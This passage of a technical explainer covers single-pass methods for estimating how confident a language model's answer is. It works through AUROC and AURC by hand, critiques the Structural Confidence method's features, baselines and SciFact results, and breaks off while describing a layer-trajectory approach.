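# Estimating confidence in a language model's answer from the structure of a single generation

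## What a confidence score is and what one generation offers to measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is about a cancer drug. Given the same instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The two answers differ by one letter, and nothing in the tone of either would alert a doctor to a possible error.

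Confidence estimation assigns a language model's answer a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A system can show the number to the user, hold back answers that score low, or pass them to a person for review. A sampling-based method generates several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. A single-pass method scores one answer without generating any others, so it can only use that answer's text, the probabilities the model computed for each word, and the internal vectors it computed along the way.

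### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses three small open models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

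Every layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions: for the current token it computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, and the weights, which add up to 1, fix how much each position contributes. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the hidden state. Each adds an update to it:

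state after the layer = state before the layer + attention updates + feed-forward update

A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation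 for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

The hidden states from one answer form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. An answer of 50 tokens from a model with 28 layers has 1,400 hidden states, or about five million numbers at the size given above, but only 50 probabilities for the chosen tokens. A token trajectory is one row of the grid, read from the first token to the last, and a layer trajectory is one column, read from the first layer to the last.

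### Confidence and uncertainty

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes between uncertainty and confidence, terms that many papers use as opposites. Uncertainty, U(x), is the spread of the model's predictions for a question x, regardless of which answer it gives. Confidence, C(x, y), depends on both the question and a particular answer y.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, an example from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), and gives Paris a probability of 0.7, Lyon 0.2 and Toulouse 0.1. A common measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Here the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms) whichever answer the model prints, but the confidence is 0.7 if it prints Paris and 0.1 if it prints Toulouse.

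The two can also differ in the opposite direction. Lin and his co-authors ask when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model could split its answers evenly between the two years and be right either way. But a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it on every run, so that its answers hardly vary and are all wrong. In their experiments, Lin and his co-authors found that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was correct.

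Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, write the quantity to estimate as

c(x, y) ≈ Pr(y is correct | x, y, h₁ … h_T)

where h₁ to h_T are the final-layer hidden states of the answer's T tokens. "Correct" still needs a rule. A test of exact wording would mark "$0.10" wrong against a reference answer of "10 cents", and a test of meaning would not. Correctness also differs from grounding, which is whether the documents given to the model support the answer. An answer copied faithfully from an outdated guideline is grounded and may well be false.

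### Token probability, stated confidence and repeated sampling

The score that takes the least computation is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the model gives to its top choice. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), but warned that the raw value is misleading on its own because wrong predictions can also have high probabilities.

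*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an example of why token probabilities can indicate confidence. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution is flat, and whichever profession the model generates is probably invented. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers look doubtful even when each token is likely. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Methods therefore usually average over the tokens or take the least probable one. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out, token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when the city is not in doubt.

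Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the results are poor, even for strong models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated probability of resolving them was 0.617, but it resolved about a tenth (0.103), though it tended to state higher probabilities for the problems it solved. Open conjectures are an extreme test, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its observed accuracy, so answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Small models do worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal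 Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

Sampling-based methods rest on the idea that a model will repeat what it knows well, while details it invents will vary from sample to sample. SelfCheckGPT takes one main answer, draws 20 more at random, and compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample. In one of its five variants, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "No" as 1, and the score is the average, so a sentence supported by 15 of 20 samples scores 0.25. Manakul and his co-authors tested the method on 238 passages containing 1,908 sentences, which at 20 samples per passage means 4,760 extra passages and 38,160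 comparisons.

Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method, samples ten answers and clusters them by meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, takes each cluster's share of the samples as its probability and computes the entropy of those shares. Seven answers meaning Paris, two Lyon and one Toulouse give 0.80 again. This is uncertainty in the strict sense, one value for the question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors the model makes consistently, because ten samples of the same misconception form a single cluster with an entropy of zero.

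The methods a user can apply depend on their access to the model. Black-box access provides only the generated text, grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access further adds hidden states and attention weights. Providers also change what they expose. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but became available later.

| Method | Cost beyond the answer itself | Access |
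|---|---|---|
| MSP and other token probabilities | Almost nothing | Grey-box |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens, or one short follow-up | Black-box |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 more generations in the original experiments, plus comparisons sentence by sentence | Black-box |
| Semantic entropy | Ten generations, plus up to 45 pairs to compare for meaning | Black-box with cluster shares; grey-box in the original form |
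| Hidden states and attention | Storing the vectors, or one more run of the finished text through the network | White-box |

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) attributes the computational demands of semantic entropy mainly to generating several samples and then making a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the sample size. Going from ten samples to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

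When a provider exposes only text, a second model can stand in for the one that wrote the answer. Manakul et al. tried this with probabilities, using LLaMA in place of GPT-3, and the substitute did noticeably worse. For hidden states, the substitute is a proxy encoder, a separate and smaller model that reads the finished text and produces its own vectors. Those vectors describe how the encoder processes the answer, and can reflect the original model's computation only through the text that model wrote.

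### Why structure might add information

Liang and colleagues argue that measurements taken earlier in a model's computation contain at least as much information as those taken later, because each stage is determined by the one before it and loses some information. The updates add up to the hidden state, but a sum does not preserve its parts (2 + 3 and 4 + 1 both make 5). The hidden state determines the token probabilities, but the normalisation before the final readout discards the vector's length. The probabilities determine how the answers spread over meanings, but sorting by meaning discards the wording.

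They illustrate this with a mathematics question to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers broader evidence that a model's internal state can contain such information without its output reflecting it. It reports one direction in the models' internal vectors that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them is below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, so the percentage a model writes down has little to do with its internal accuracy signal.

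The information in a model's internal numbers may still be hard to use. A scorer has to learn which of the millions of numbers matter, usually from answers that people or other programs have already marked right or wrong. In the experiment by Liang and his co-authors, the internal measurements added only a little to the information from sampled answers.

Yang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that when a model is confident, its next-token distributions are peaked and its attention is stable, so its hidden states move smoothly from token to token. When it is uncertain, the distributions flatten, attention shifts, and the path of hidden states becomes jagged. This is plausible, but if flat distributions cause the jaggedness, token probabilities should already reflect much of the same uncertainty, and the shape of the path is worth measuring only for what they miss. The path could also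 jump when the model is confident, for instance because the answer lists several unrelated things.

The word "structural" has two meanings in this literature. *Trust in One Round* (Yang et al.) uses it for the shape of a trajectory, which its method, Structural Confidence, measures in the hidden states of a proxy encoder. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang et al.) uses it only for what individual components add to the residual stream, including the attention weights and feed-forward activations behind each update, and calls anything computed from hidden states "representational". The distance between the hidden states of two neighbouring tokens is therefore structural in the first paper but representational in the second. The attention pattern of a single head is structural in the second paper and isn't used in the first. A definition broad enough for both papers is that a structural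 signal is any measurement of the form of one generation: the path of its hidden states, its attention pattern, or the shape of its text or probability sequence.

### AUROC and AURC, worked by hand

Researchers test a confidence score by computing it for questions with known answers and checking whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones. The table lists six answers, three right and three wrong, in order of score. The last two columns show what happens if a system accepts every answer down to that row.

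| Score | Outcome | Wrong among accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0 of 1 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 1 of 2 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | right | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.60 | right | 1 of 4 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 2 of 5 | 0.400 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 3 of 6 | 0.500 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The correct answer at 0.95 scores higher than all three wrong ones, while those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two and lower than the wrong answer at 0.90. The correct answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.778. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of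 model and task, where semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy computed over exact wordings averaged 0.691.

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance levels, so lower is better. The six error rates in the table average 0.331. Because half the answers are wrong, even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of 0.192. This minimum depends on the share of wrong answers, which makes AURC values hard to compare between datasets of different difficulty.

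Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different AURCs. If the outcomes are reordered as right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, AUROC is still seven out of nine, but AURC falls to 0.289 because the top two answers are now both right. AURC penalises mistakes near the top of the list more heavily, and those are the ones a user would see with a high score.

AUROC and AURC use only the order of the scores, so halving all six scores changes neither measure. The scores in the table average 0.675 although only half the answers are right, and neither measure detects that mismatch. Of the 146 surveyed papers that Liang and colleagues found testing against correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures, so their results cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

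### From measurement to decision

A working system needs four steps. First, it takes one or more measurements, such as the average distance between neighbouring hidden states. Second, a scorer turns them into a single number. The scorer may be a fixed formula or a small trained model, and one trained on the language model's internal vectors to predict a label such as right or wrong is called a probe. Third, calibration adjusts the number so that it can serve as a probability. Fourth, the system decides what to do with the answer. In the simplest case, it accepts answers that score above a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a reviewer, which is called selective answering.

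With a threshold of 0.7, a system would accept the top three answers in the table. One of them, scored 0.90, is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with a high score. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would send all three wrong answers to review, but also two correct ones.

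## The path of hidden states from token to token

Structural Confidence, Yang and colleagues' method, estimates confidence from how smoothly hidden states change from one token to the next. GPT-4o answers a question once, with greedy decoding. BERT-base, a much smaller and older model with public weights, then processes the question and answer together and produces one hidden state per token. A program condenses this sequence of hidden states into 70 numbers, and a set of decision trees converts them into a probability that the answer is correct.

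Yang and colleagues use BERT as a proxy encoder because OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's hidden states. They do not train BERT further, and they use only the 768-dimensional vectors from its final layer. They cut the text off at 256 tokens. Since the question comes first, a long one can push part of the answer past the cutoff.

### The 70 features

| Family | What it measures | Features |
|---|---|---|
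| Spectral: frequency | How strongly the trajectory rises and falls at 16 slow rates | 32 |
| Spectral: graph | Whether the hidden states fall into separate clumps | 16 |
| Local variation | The steps from each token to the next | 6 |
| Shape coherence | The spread of distances between all pairs of tokens | 16 |

Local variation is the easiest to picture. The step into token t is the straight-line distance between neighbouring hidden states:

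Δ_t = ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖

The six features are the total path length (the sum of the step lengths), the mean and variance of the step lengths, the distance from the first state to the last, the variance of the states, and the length of the average state vector.

The frequency features use the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different speeds. With N positions, numbered from 0, the component at frequency k is

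F_k = Σ h_t · e^(−2πikt/N), with power |F_k|²

where k counts the cycles a wave completes across the whole sequence. High power at a small k means slow drift, and high power at a large k means rapid alternation. At k = 0 the component is just the sum of the states, so the method starts at k = 1 and stops at k = 16. Each frequency has one power for each of the 768 dimensions, and the method keeps the mean and the maximum, which makes 32 features.

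The graph features link tokens that have similar hidden states. If the matrix W holds the similarity of every pair of tokens, and the diagonal matrix D holds each token's total similarity to the others, the normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

The method keeps the 16 smallest eigenvalues of L. For example, suppose four tokens form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair. If the similarity between the pairs is 0.5, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 1. If the similarity is 0.05, the eigenvalue drops to 0.18. If it is 0, the eigenvalue is also 0 and the graph splits into two disconnected parts. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 as long as no similarity is negative, so one of the 16 features never varies.

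For shape coherence, the program computes the distance ‖h_i − h_j‖ for every pair of tokens, sorts the distances into 16 bins and records the share in each bin. A text of 256 tokens has 32,640 such distances.

To see what these features measure, suppose a hidden state were one number instead of 768. A smooth path might run 0, 1, 2, 3, while a jagged path might visit the same points in the order 0, 2, 1, 3.

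| Measurement | Smooth: 0, 1, 2, 3 | Jagged: 0, 2, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Total path length | 3 | 5 |
| Mean step | 1 | 1.67 |
| Variance of steps | 0 | 0.22 |
| Distance from first to last | 3 | 3 |
| Variance of states | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Length of centroid | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Power at k = 1 (slow) | 8 | 2 |
| Power at k = 2 (fast) | 4 | 16 |
| Pairwise distances | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |

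The steps and the powers separate the two paths clearly, but the pairwise distances do not, because they ignore the order of the tokens. A graph built from similarity alone ignores it too. Together with the variance of the states and the centroid, these account for 34 of the 70 features, and shuffling the hidden states would not change any of them. BERT's vectors do depend on word order, but these 34 features ignore the sequence in which the vectors occur.

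Yang and colleagues expect uncertainty to add high-frequency movement, yet their frequency features keep only the 16 slowest frequencies. They pad shorter texts with zeros to 256 positions, so k = 16 corresponds to one cycle every 16 tokens, and a jump from one token to the next lies far outside that band. In the toy example, the jagged path shows up at the slow frequency only as a loss of power, which can also result from short vectors or a text with few tokens.

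By default, the program computes every feature on the full trajectory and on overlapping windows of five tokens. It averages the window values, then takes the mean of that average and the full-trajectory value, although the two can differ greatly in size. For example, a path of 101 tokens with steps of length 1 has a total length of 100, while each window has a length of 4, so the feature becomes 52. A five-token window also has only five Laplacian eigenvalues to fill 16 places.

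The scorer is a gradient-boosted tree model built with LightGBM. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the variance of the steps exceeds some value, and outputs a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum of their outputs, z, into a probability. Yang and colleagues describe the trees as shallow and few in one place, and as 200 trees of unlimited depth in another. A second version of the scorer also receives a sentence embedding, a single vector that summarises the text's meaning.

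### Why answer length still gets through

Yang et al. call their features length-agnostic because every text yields 70 of them, but the values of those features can still depend on length. On the full trajectory, the total path length divided by the mean step is exactly T − 1, where T is the number of tokens. With a mean step of 1, the total path length is therefore 19 for a text of 20 tokens and 199 for a text of 200. The graph features also change meaning with length, since the 16 smallest eigenvalues are most of the spectrum for a text of 20 tokens but a small fraction of it for a text of 200.

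The frequency features depend on length too, because of the zeros. Yang et al. maintain that padding leaves the retained power unaffected because they keep only low frequencies. A trajectory that never moves is enough to test this. Let every hidden state be the same vector, with a single entry of 1, for T tokens, and fill the remaining positions up to N = 256 with zeros. The sum in F_k is then a geometric series, and its power is

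|F_k|² = sin²(πkT/N) / sin²(πk/N)

| Tokens before padding | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 972 | 830 | 630 | 415 |
| 64 | 3,320 | 1,660 | 369 | 0 |
| 128 | 6,641 | 0 | 738 | 0 |
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constant sequence does not vary, so every entry would be zero without padding. Padding turns the sequence into a block of ones followed by zeros, and the drop to zero is a slow movement. Its power is concentrated in the low frequencies that the method keeps, and the length of the text can be determined from the pattern.

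Real trajectories change from token to token, but each is the sum of a constant centroid and the variation around it, so padding affects the centroid in the same way as it affects the constant vector. Subtracting the centroid before padding would remove this effect, but Yang and colleagues compute their features on the raw trajectories.

The trees could therefore learn that long texts are more often wrong, or more often right, and the result would look like evidence about the shape of the path. Training the same trees on the token count alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from length. The same check matters for many other structural signals.

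### Results on three datasets

The experiments use three collections of statements with known labels. FEVER contains general claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, SciFact contains claims from the biomedical literature, and WikiBio contains short biographies. After removing malformed outputs, Yang et al. had 1,893 instances from FEVER, 809 from SciFact and 780 from WikiBio, each with one GPT-4o answer and a label of correct or incorrect. The table gives the AUROC of each scorer, where random guessing would score 0.5.

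| Scorer | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure alone | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Sentence embedding alone | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Structure plus embedding | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |
| Mean token log-probability, from a substitute model | 0.438 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| "Semantic entropy" on one answer | 0.432 | 0.512 | 0.453 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster centre | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
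| "SelfCheckGPT" on one answer | 0.700 | 0.458 | 0.564 |

Structure alone is a weak signal. If these figures include every instance in each dataset, random guessing would score within about 0.03 of 0.5 on FEVER, and within about 0.04 on the two smaller datasets, 95% of the time. By that estimate, structure clearly beats guessing only on FEVER. On SciFact and WikiBio, it also does worse than the distance to the nearest cluster centre, which measures how unusual a text's vector is and needs no correctness labels.

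The embedding accounts for nearly all the combined scorer's accuracy. Adding 70 structural features to it raises AUROC by 0.001 on FEVER and 0.003 on WikiBio. Yang and colleagues describe these increases as small but consistent, but they are far too small to distinguish from chance on datasets of this size. Adding the features raises AUPR (the area under the precision–recall curve) by 0.024 on WikiBio but lowers it by 0.001 on FEVER.

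Even this comparison depends on which embedding they used. They describe it as text-embedding-3-large, a separate OpenAI model, when explaining the method, but as the average of BERT's own hidden states when explaining the experiments. If the combined scorer used one and the embedding-only scorer used the other, the difference between them would not isolate the effect of adding structure.

The AUPR values also suggest that the labels may record something other than whether GPT-4o reached the right verdict. A random ranking has an AUPR equal to the share of correct answers, so we can roughly estimate that share from the AUPR of scorers whose AUROC is near 0.5. The estimate is about 0.25 on FEVER, 0.30 on WikiBio and 0.68 on SciFact. This would mean GPT-4o was right about only a quarter of the FEVER claims, while random guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would get half of them right.

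Yang et al. also report that the structural scorers are better calibrated than the probability baselines on FEVER and WikiBio. They name two measures, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and outcome) and the expected calibration error, but give no values for either. The better calibration could come largely from training on labelled answers rather than from structure. The trees learn the overall share of correct answers from those labels, whereas the token log-probabilities were not fitted to them. A scorer that gave every answer that share as its score would be well calibrated, even though it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

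### Below chance on SciFact

Yang and colleagues write that structural signals "degrade smoothly rather than catastrophically" on SciFact, and that an AUROC of 0.460 retains a non-trivial signal. That AUROC is slightly worse than guessing, though with 809 instances the difference could be due to chance. The combined scorer's AUROC of 0.335 is too low to be due to chance. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the scorer ranks the wrong one higher about two times in three.

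The embedding's 0.255 is even stranger, because reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than any value in the table. The embedding evidently carries information about correctness on SciFact, but the trained scorer tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

One possible explanation is the way the dataset was made. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact from sentences in which scientific articles cite earlier work. These sentences usually agree with the work they cite, so an expert wrote negations of existing claims to obtain refuted ones. Changing "slows" to "speeds" in the claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", for example, would leave its embedding almost the same but reverse its truth value. If GPT-4o tended to give both versions the same verdict, it would be right on one and wrong on the other. A scorer trained on only one version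 would then confidently give the other the wrong label. Nobody has tested whether this happened, and an error in handling the labels could produce the same reversal.

The size of the SciFact set is also puzzling. Yang et al. use 809 instances and describe the labels as binary, support or refute. The training portion of SciFact has the same number of claims, but Wadden et al. marked 304 of them as having too little evidence for either label. If Yang et al. used that portion, more than a third of their instances would need a correctness label from another source.

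A scorer that reads only text can also do better by picking up on quirks in how people wrote the claims. Wadden and colleagues trained a model on the claims alone, without the scientific abstracts, and it chose among three labels with 44.5% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for always choosing the most common label. They took the small difference as a sign that the negations had left no obvious traces. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a claim-only model did much better than random guessing or always choosing the most common label. So a good result on SciFact would not by itself show that a scorer had found signs of uncertainty.

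Yang and colleagues report different values for the same scorers on SciFact in their ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of the method to see what each contributes.

| Scorer on SciFact | AUROC in the main results | AUROC in the ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | 0.475 | 0.449 |
| Shape coherence | 0.522 | 0.499 |
| Local variation | 0.515 | 0.455 |
| All 70 structural features | 0.460 | 0.460 |
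| Embedding alone | 0.255 | 0.350 |
| Structure plus embedding | 0.335 | 0.347 |

Adding structure to the embedding raises AUROC by 0.080 in the main results but lowers it by 0.003 in the ablations. The AUROC for the embedding alone differs by 0.095 between the two sets of results, which is hard to reconcile with Yang et al.'s report that their scores stayed stable across random seeds and data splits.

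The ablations offer some support for the claim that the three families measure different things. Spectral features do best on FEVER (0.579), shape coherence on SciFact (0.499) and local variation on WikiBio (0.570). All 70 features together score 0.574, 0.460 and 0.559 on the same datasets, below the best single family each time, so there is no sign that the families reinforce one another. The combination may still be the safer choice, since someone choosing a family in advance would not know which one to pick.

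Another ablation compressed the 70 features with principal component analysis, which replaces them with fewer weighted sums. On FEVER, AUROC fell from 0.574 to 0.552 with 32 sums, 0.544 with 16 and 0.534 with eight. The drop with 32 sums is modest, as one would expect if many features overlap, but with eight, more than half of the margin over guessing is lost. On SciFact, the printed values fall from 0.460 to 0.395, although Yang et al. mention small gains from compression.

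They also trained one scorer on all three datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They report only a marginal decline for the structural features, but these features already scored close to 0.5, so they had little room to decline.

### What the baselines measured

The scorer that the results call SelfCheckGPT lacks the part that gives the method its name. In the version that Manakul and colleagues built on natural language inference, a separate model judges whether one text contradicts another. It produces a raw score z_c for contradiction and z_e for entailment, and converts them into a probability:

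P(contradict) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_c) + e^(z_e))

A sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing hallucination detectors, implements the method in nearly the same way and lists sampled responses as a requirement. It uses the highest sentence score as the score for the whole answer.

Yang et al. describe SelfCheckGPT as having a "single-pass design" and ran the contradiction check on GPT-4o's one fixed answer, without drawing samples. With no other answers to compare, the check can only find contradictions within the existing material, such as between the claim and the answer. It cannot measure whether GPT-4o would give the same answer again. Even so, it had the highest AUROC of any scorer on FEVER.

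A fair comparison would have needed only a few samples. Manakul and colleagues found that accuracy rises smoothly as samples are added, with diminishing gains. For the variant that asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence being checked, the rank correlation with human judgements of whole passages was 0.764 with four samples and 0.783 with 20.

The semantic entropy baseline has the same problem, because a single answer has no spread of meanings to measure. Yang et al. replaced the original measure with a score computed from entailment probabilities on the single answer, so the replacement's AUROC of 0.432 on FEVER doesn't show how well semantic entropy performs.

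Yang and colleagues took their token probabilities from the wrong model. They ran GPT-4o's finished answer through an open-weight model and recorded the probability that this second model gave to each token. Their reason was that GPT-4o's own probabilities were unavailable in their setting. OpenAI did offer them for GPT-4o, and its guide *Using logprobs* (2023) includes code that requests them. Token probabilities are not available for every model, however. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the same interface, supported settings can vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

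Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA's probabilities were much less useful than GPT-3's own for assessing the factuality of GPT-3's text. Average log-probability identified factual sentences with an AUPR of 0.540 using GPT-3 and 0.413 using LLaMA-30B, compared with 0.270 for guessing. For a score based on the least probable token in each sentence, the correlation with human judgements of whole passages fell from 0.578 with GPT-3's probabilities to −0.228 with LLaMA's. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models differ in how they phrase things, so one model can assign a low probability to an ordinary word in another model's text.

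On FEVER and WikiBio, Yang et al. found that trees trained on BERT's vectors rank GPT-4o's answers better than an untrained average of another model's probabilities does. Their conclusion that the trajectory captures information about correctness "that simple likelihoods cannot" is broader than this result supports, because the experiment leaves open whether structure adds anything to GPT-4o's own probabilities.

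### What the method costs

Structural Confidence needs little computation after GPT-4o has answered: one pass through BERT, some arithmetic on an ordinary processor and a run through the trees. Yang et al. measured the computation and time for the confidence estimate alone, on a laptop with an RTX 3080 graphics card. Their contradiction check on one answer needed six times as many arithmetic operations as Structural Confidence and took five times as long. A five-module pipeline modelled on RACE, an earlier method that checks answers and reasoning for consistency, needed four times as many operations and took three times as long, though the accuracy results do not include it.

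Yang et al. report that on FEVER, Structural Confidence needs 3% of the operations, 4% of the running time and 7% of the memory of SelfCheckGPT with five generations. Multiplying the sixfold difference by five gives a thirtyfold difference, which is about the 3% reported for operations. Yang et al. extrapolated costs for larger numbers of samples in this way, so the savings are estimates for a sampling method whose accuracy they never measured.

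The savings in computation also come mostly from the embedding. If the embedding is the average of BERT's hidden states, it comes from the same pass through BERT and needs no eigenvalues or pairwise distances, yet on FEVER and WikiBio it does almost as well alone as with the 70 features. If it is text-embedding-3-large, the system has to call a second model, which the description of the computation as a single BERT pass leaves out. Either way, the trees need answers that someone has marked right or wrong, which SelfCheckGPT does not need. The pool for training on all three datasets together contained 5,455 instances.

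### Whose trajectory is it?

Yang and colleagues defend using BERT as a proxy for GPT-4o by arguing that many patterns of stability come more from the text of the question and answer, and from generating it word by word, than from a particular model's parameters. They do not assume that BERT reproduces what happened inside GPT-4o. They cite earlier work that found similar geometric patterns in different families of transformers, and their own results, in which features from BERT separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

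A score computed from the text alone can be a legitimate estimate of whether an answer is correct. A text can contain signs of error that any competent reader might notice, such as an odd combination of facts or a vague phrase where a name should be. BERT learned a good deal about the world from its training text, so a false statement may differ from the patterns it learned.

The score cannot measure GPT-4o's confidence, because it is computed only from the question and the printed words. Suppose GPT-4o names KRAS G12D as the target of Sotorasib in two cases, once when it gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and once when it gives it 0.4. If the question and the printed words are the same in both cases, BERT produces the same hidden states, the program computes the same 70 features, and the trees return the same score.

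Yang et al.'s explanation for why structure should work applies to a model generating text, but they measure hidden states in BERT, which does not generate the answer. They describe each hidden state as a function of the previous one, the current attention and the logits, so that uncertainty at one step disturbs the next. Uncertainty can spread roughly this way in a model that generates text, because the token it picks at one step becomes input to the next. BERT receives the finished text all at once, and each token's vector depends on the words both before and after it. A jagged trajectory in BERT can therefore reflect a change of topic, a rare word or a comma, whether or not GPT-4o was uncertain when it generated the text.

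Even if two transformers arrange nouns and verbs in similar patterns, or both show smoother paths for ordinary prose, the path in one may not reveal how sure the other was. Researchers could test BERT as a proxy by having an open-weight model answer the same questions, then computing the 70 features from both its own hidden states and BERT's. If both sets of features ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, BERT would be an adequate stand-in for that purpose. Yang and colleagues leave this comparison to future work.

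## How an answer forms from layer to layer

BERT did not generate GPT-4o's answers, so its hidden states can represent only the finished text. With an open-weight model, a program can record the computation that produced the answer. It can also read the grid of hidden states in the other direction, from the first layer to the last at one token position. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. They reason that two answers can reach the same probability through very different intermediate steps, and that these steps may help to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

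### From feed-forward updates to a score

Each prompt contains a question and four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The model's next token is its choice, so the computation behind that choice ends at the last position of the prompt. The baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of the four letters' probabilities after a softmax over those letters alone.

At that position, the feed-forward network in layer ℓ adds an update m_ℓ to the hidden state. A program records the update from every layer and keeps a running total:

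s_ℓ = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_ℓ

The path is the sequence of totals from s_1 to s_L, where L is the number of layers. It omits the attention updates and the token's initial vector, so it is only part of the full layer trajectory. Eusebi and colleagues chose feed-forward updates because earlier research had found these networks important for storing and recalling facts. If an attention head copies the wrong detail from a passage in the prompt, the mistake affects the path only through how later feed-forward networks respond to it.

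The program then computes eleven features of the path at every layer. In the formulas below, ‖m‖ is the length of a vector m, μ is the mean length of the updates, and T is the sum of their lengths. A cosine of −1 means two vectors point in opposite directions.

| Group | Feature | Value at layer ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Relative update magnitude | ‖m_ℓ‖ / μ |
| Depth | Cumulative path fraction | (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖) / T |
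| Local shape | Consecutive cosine | cos(m_(ℓ−1), m_ℓ) |
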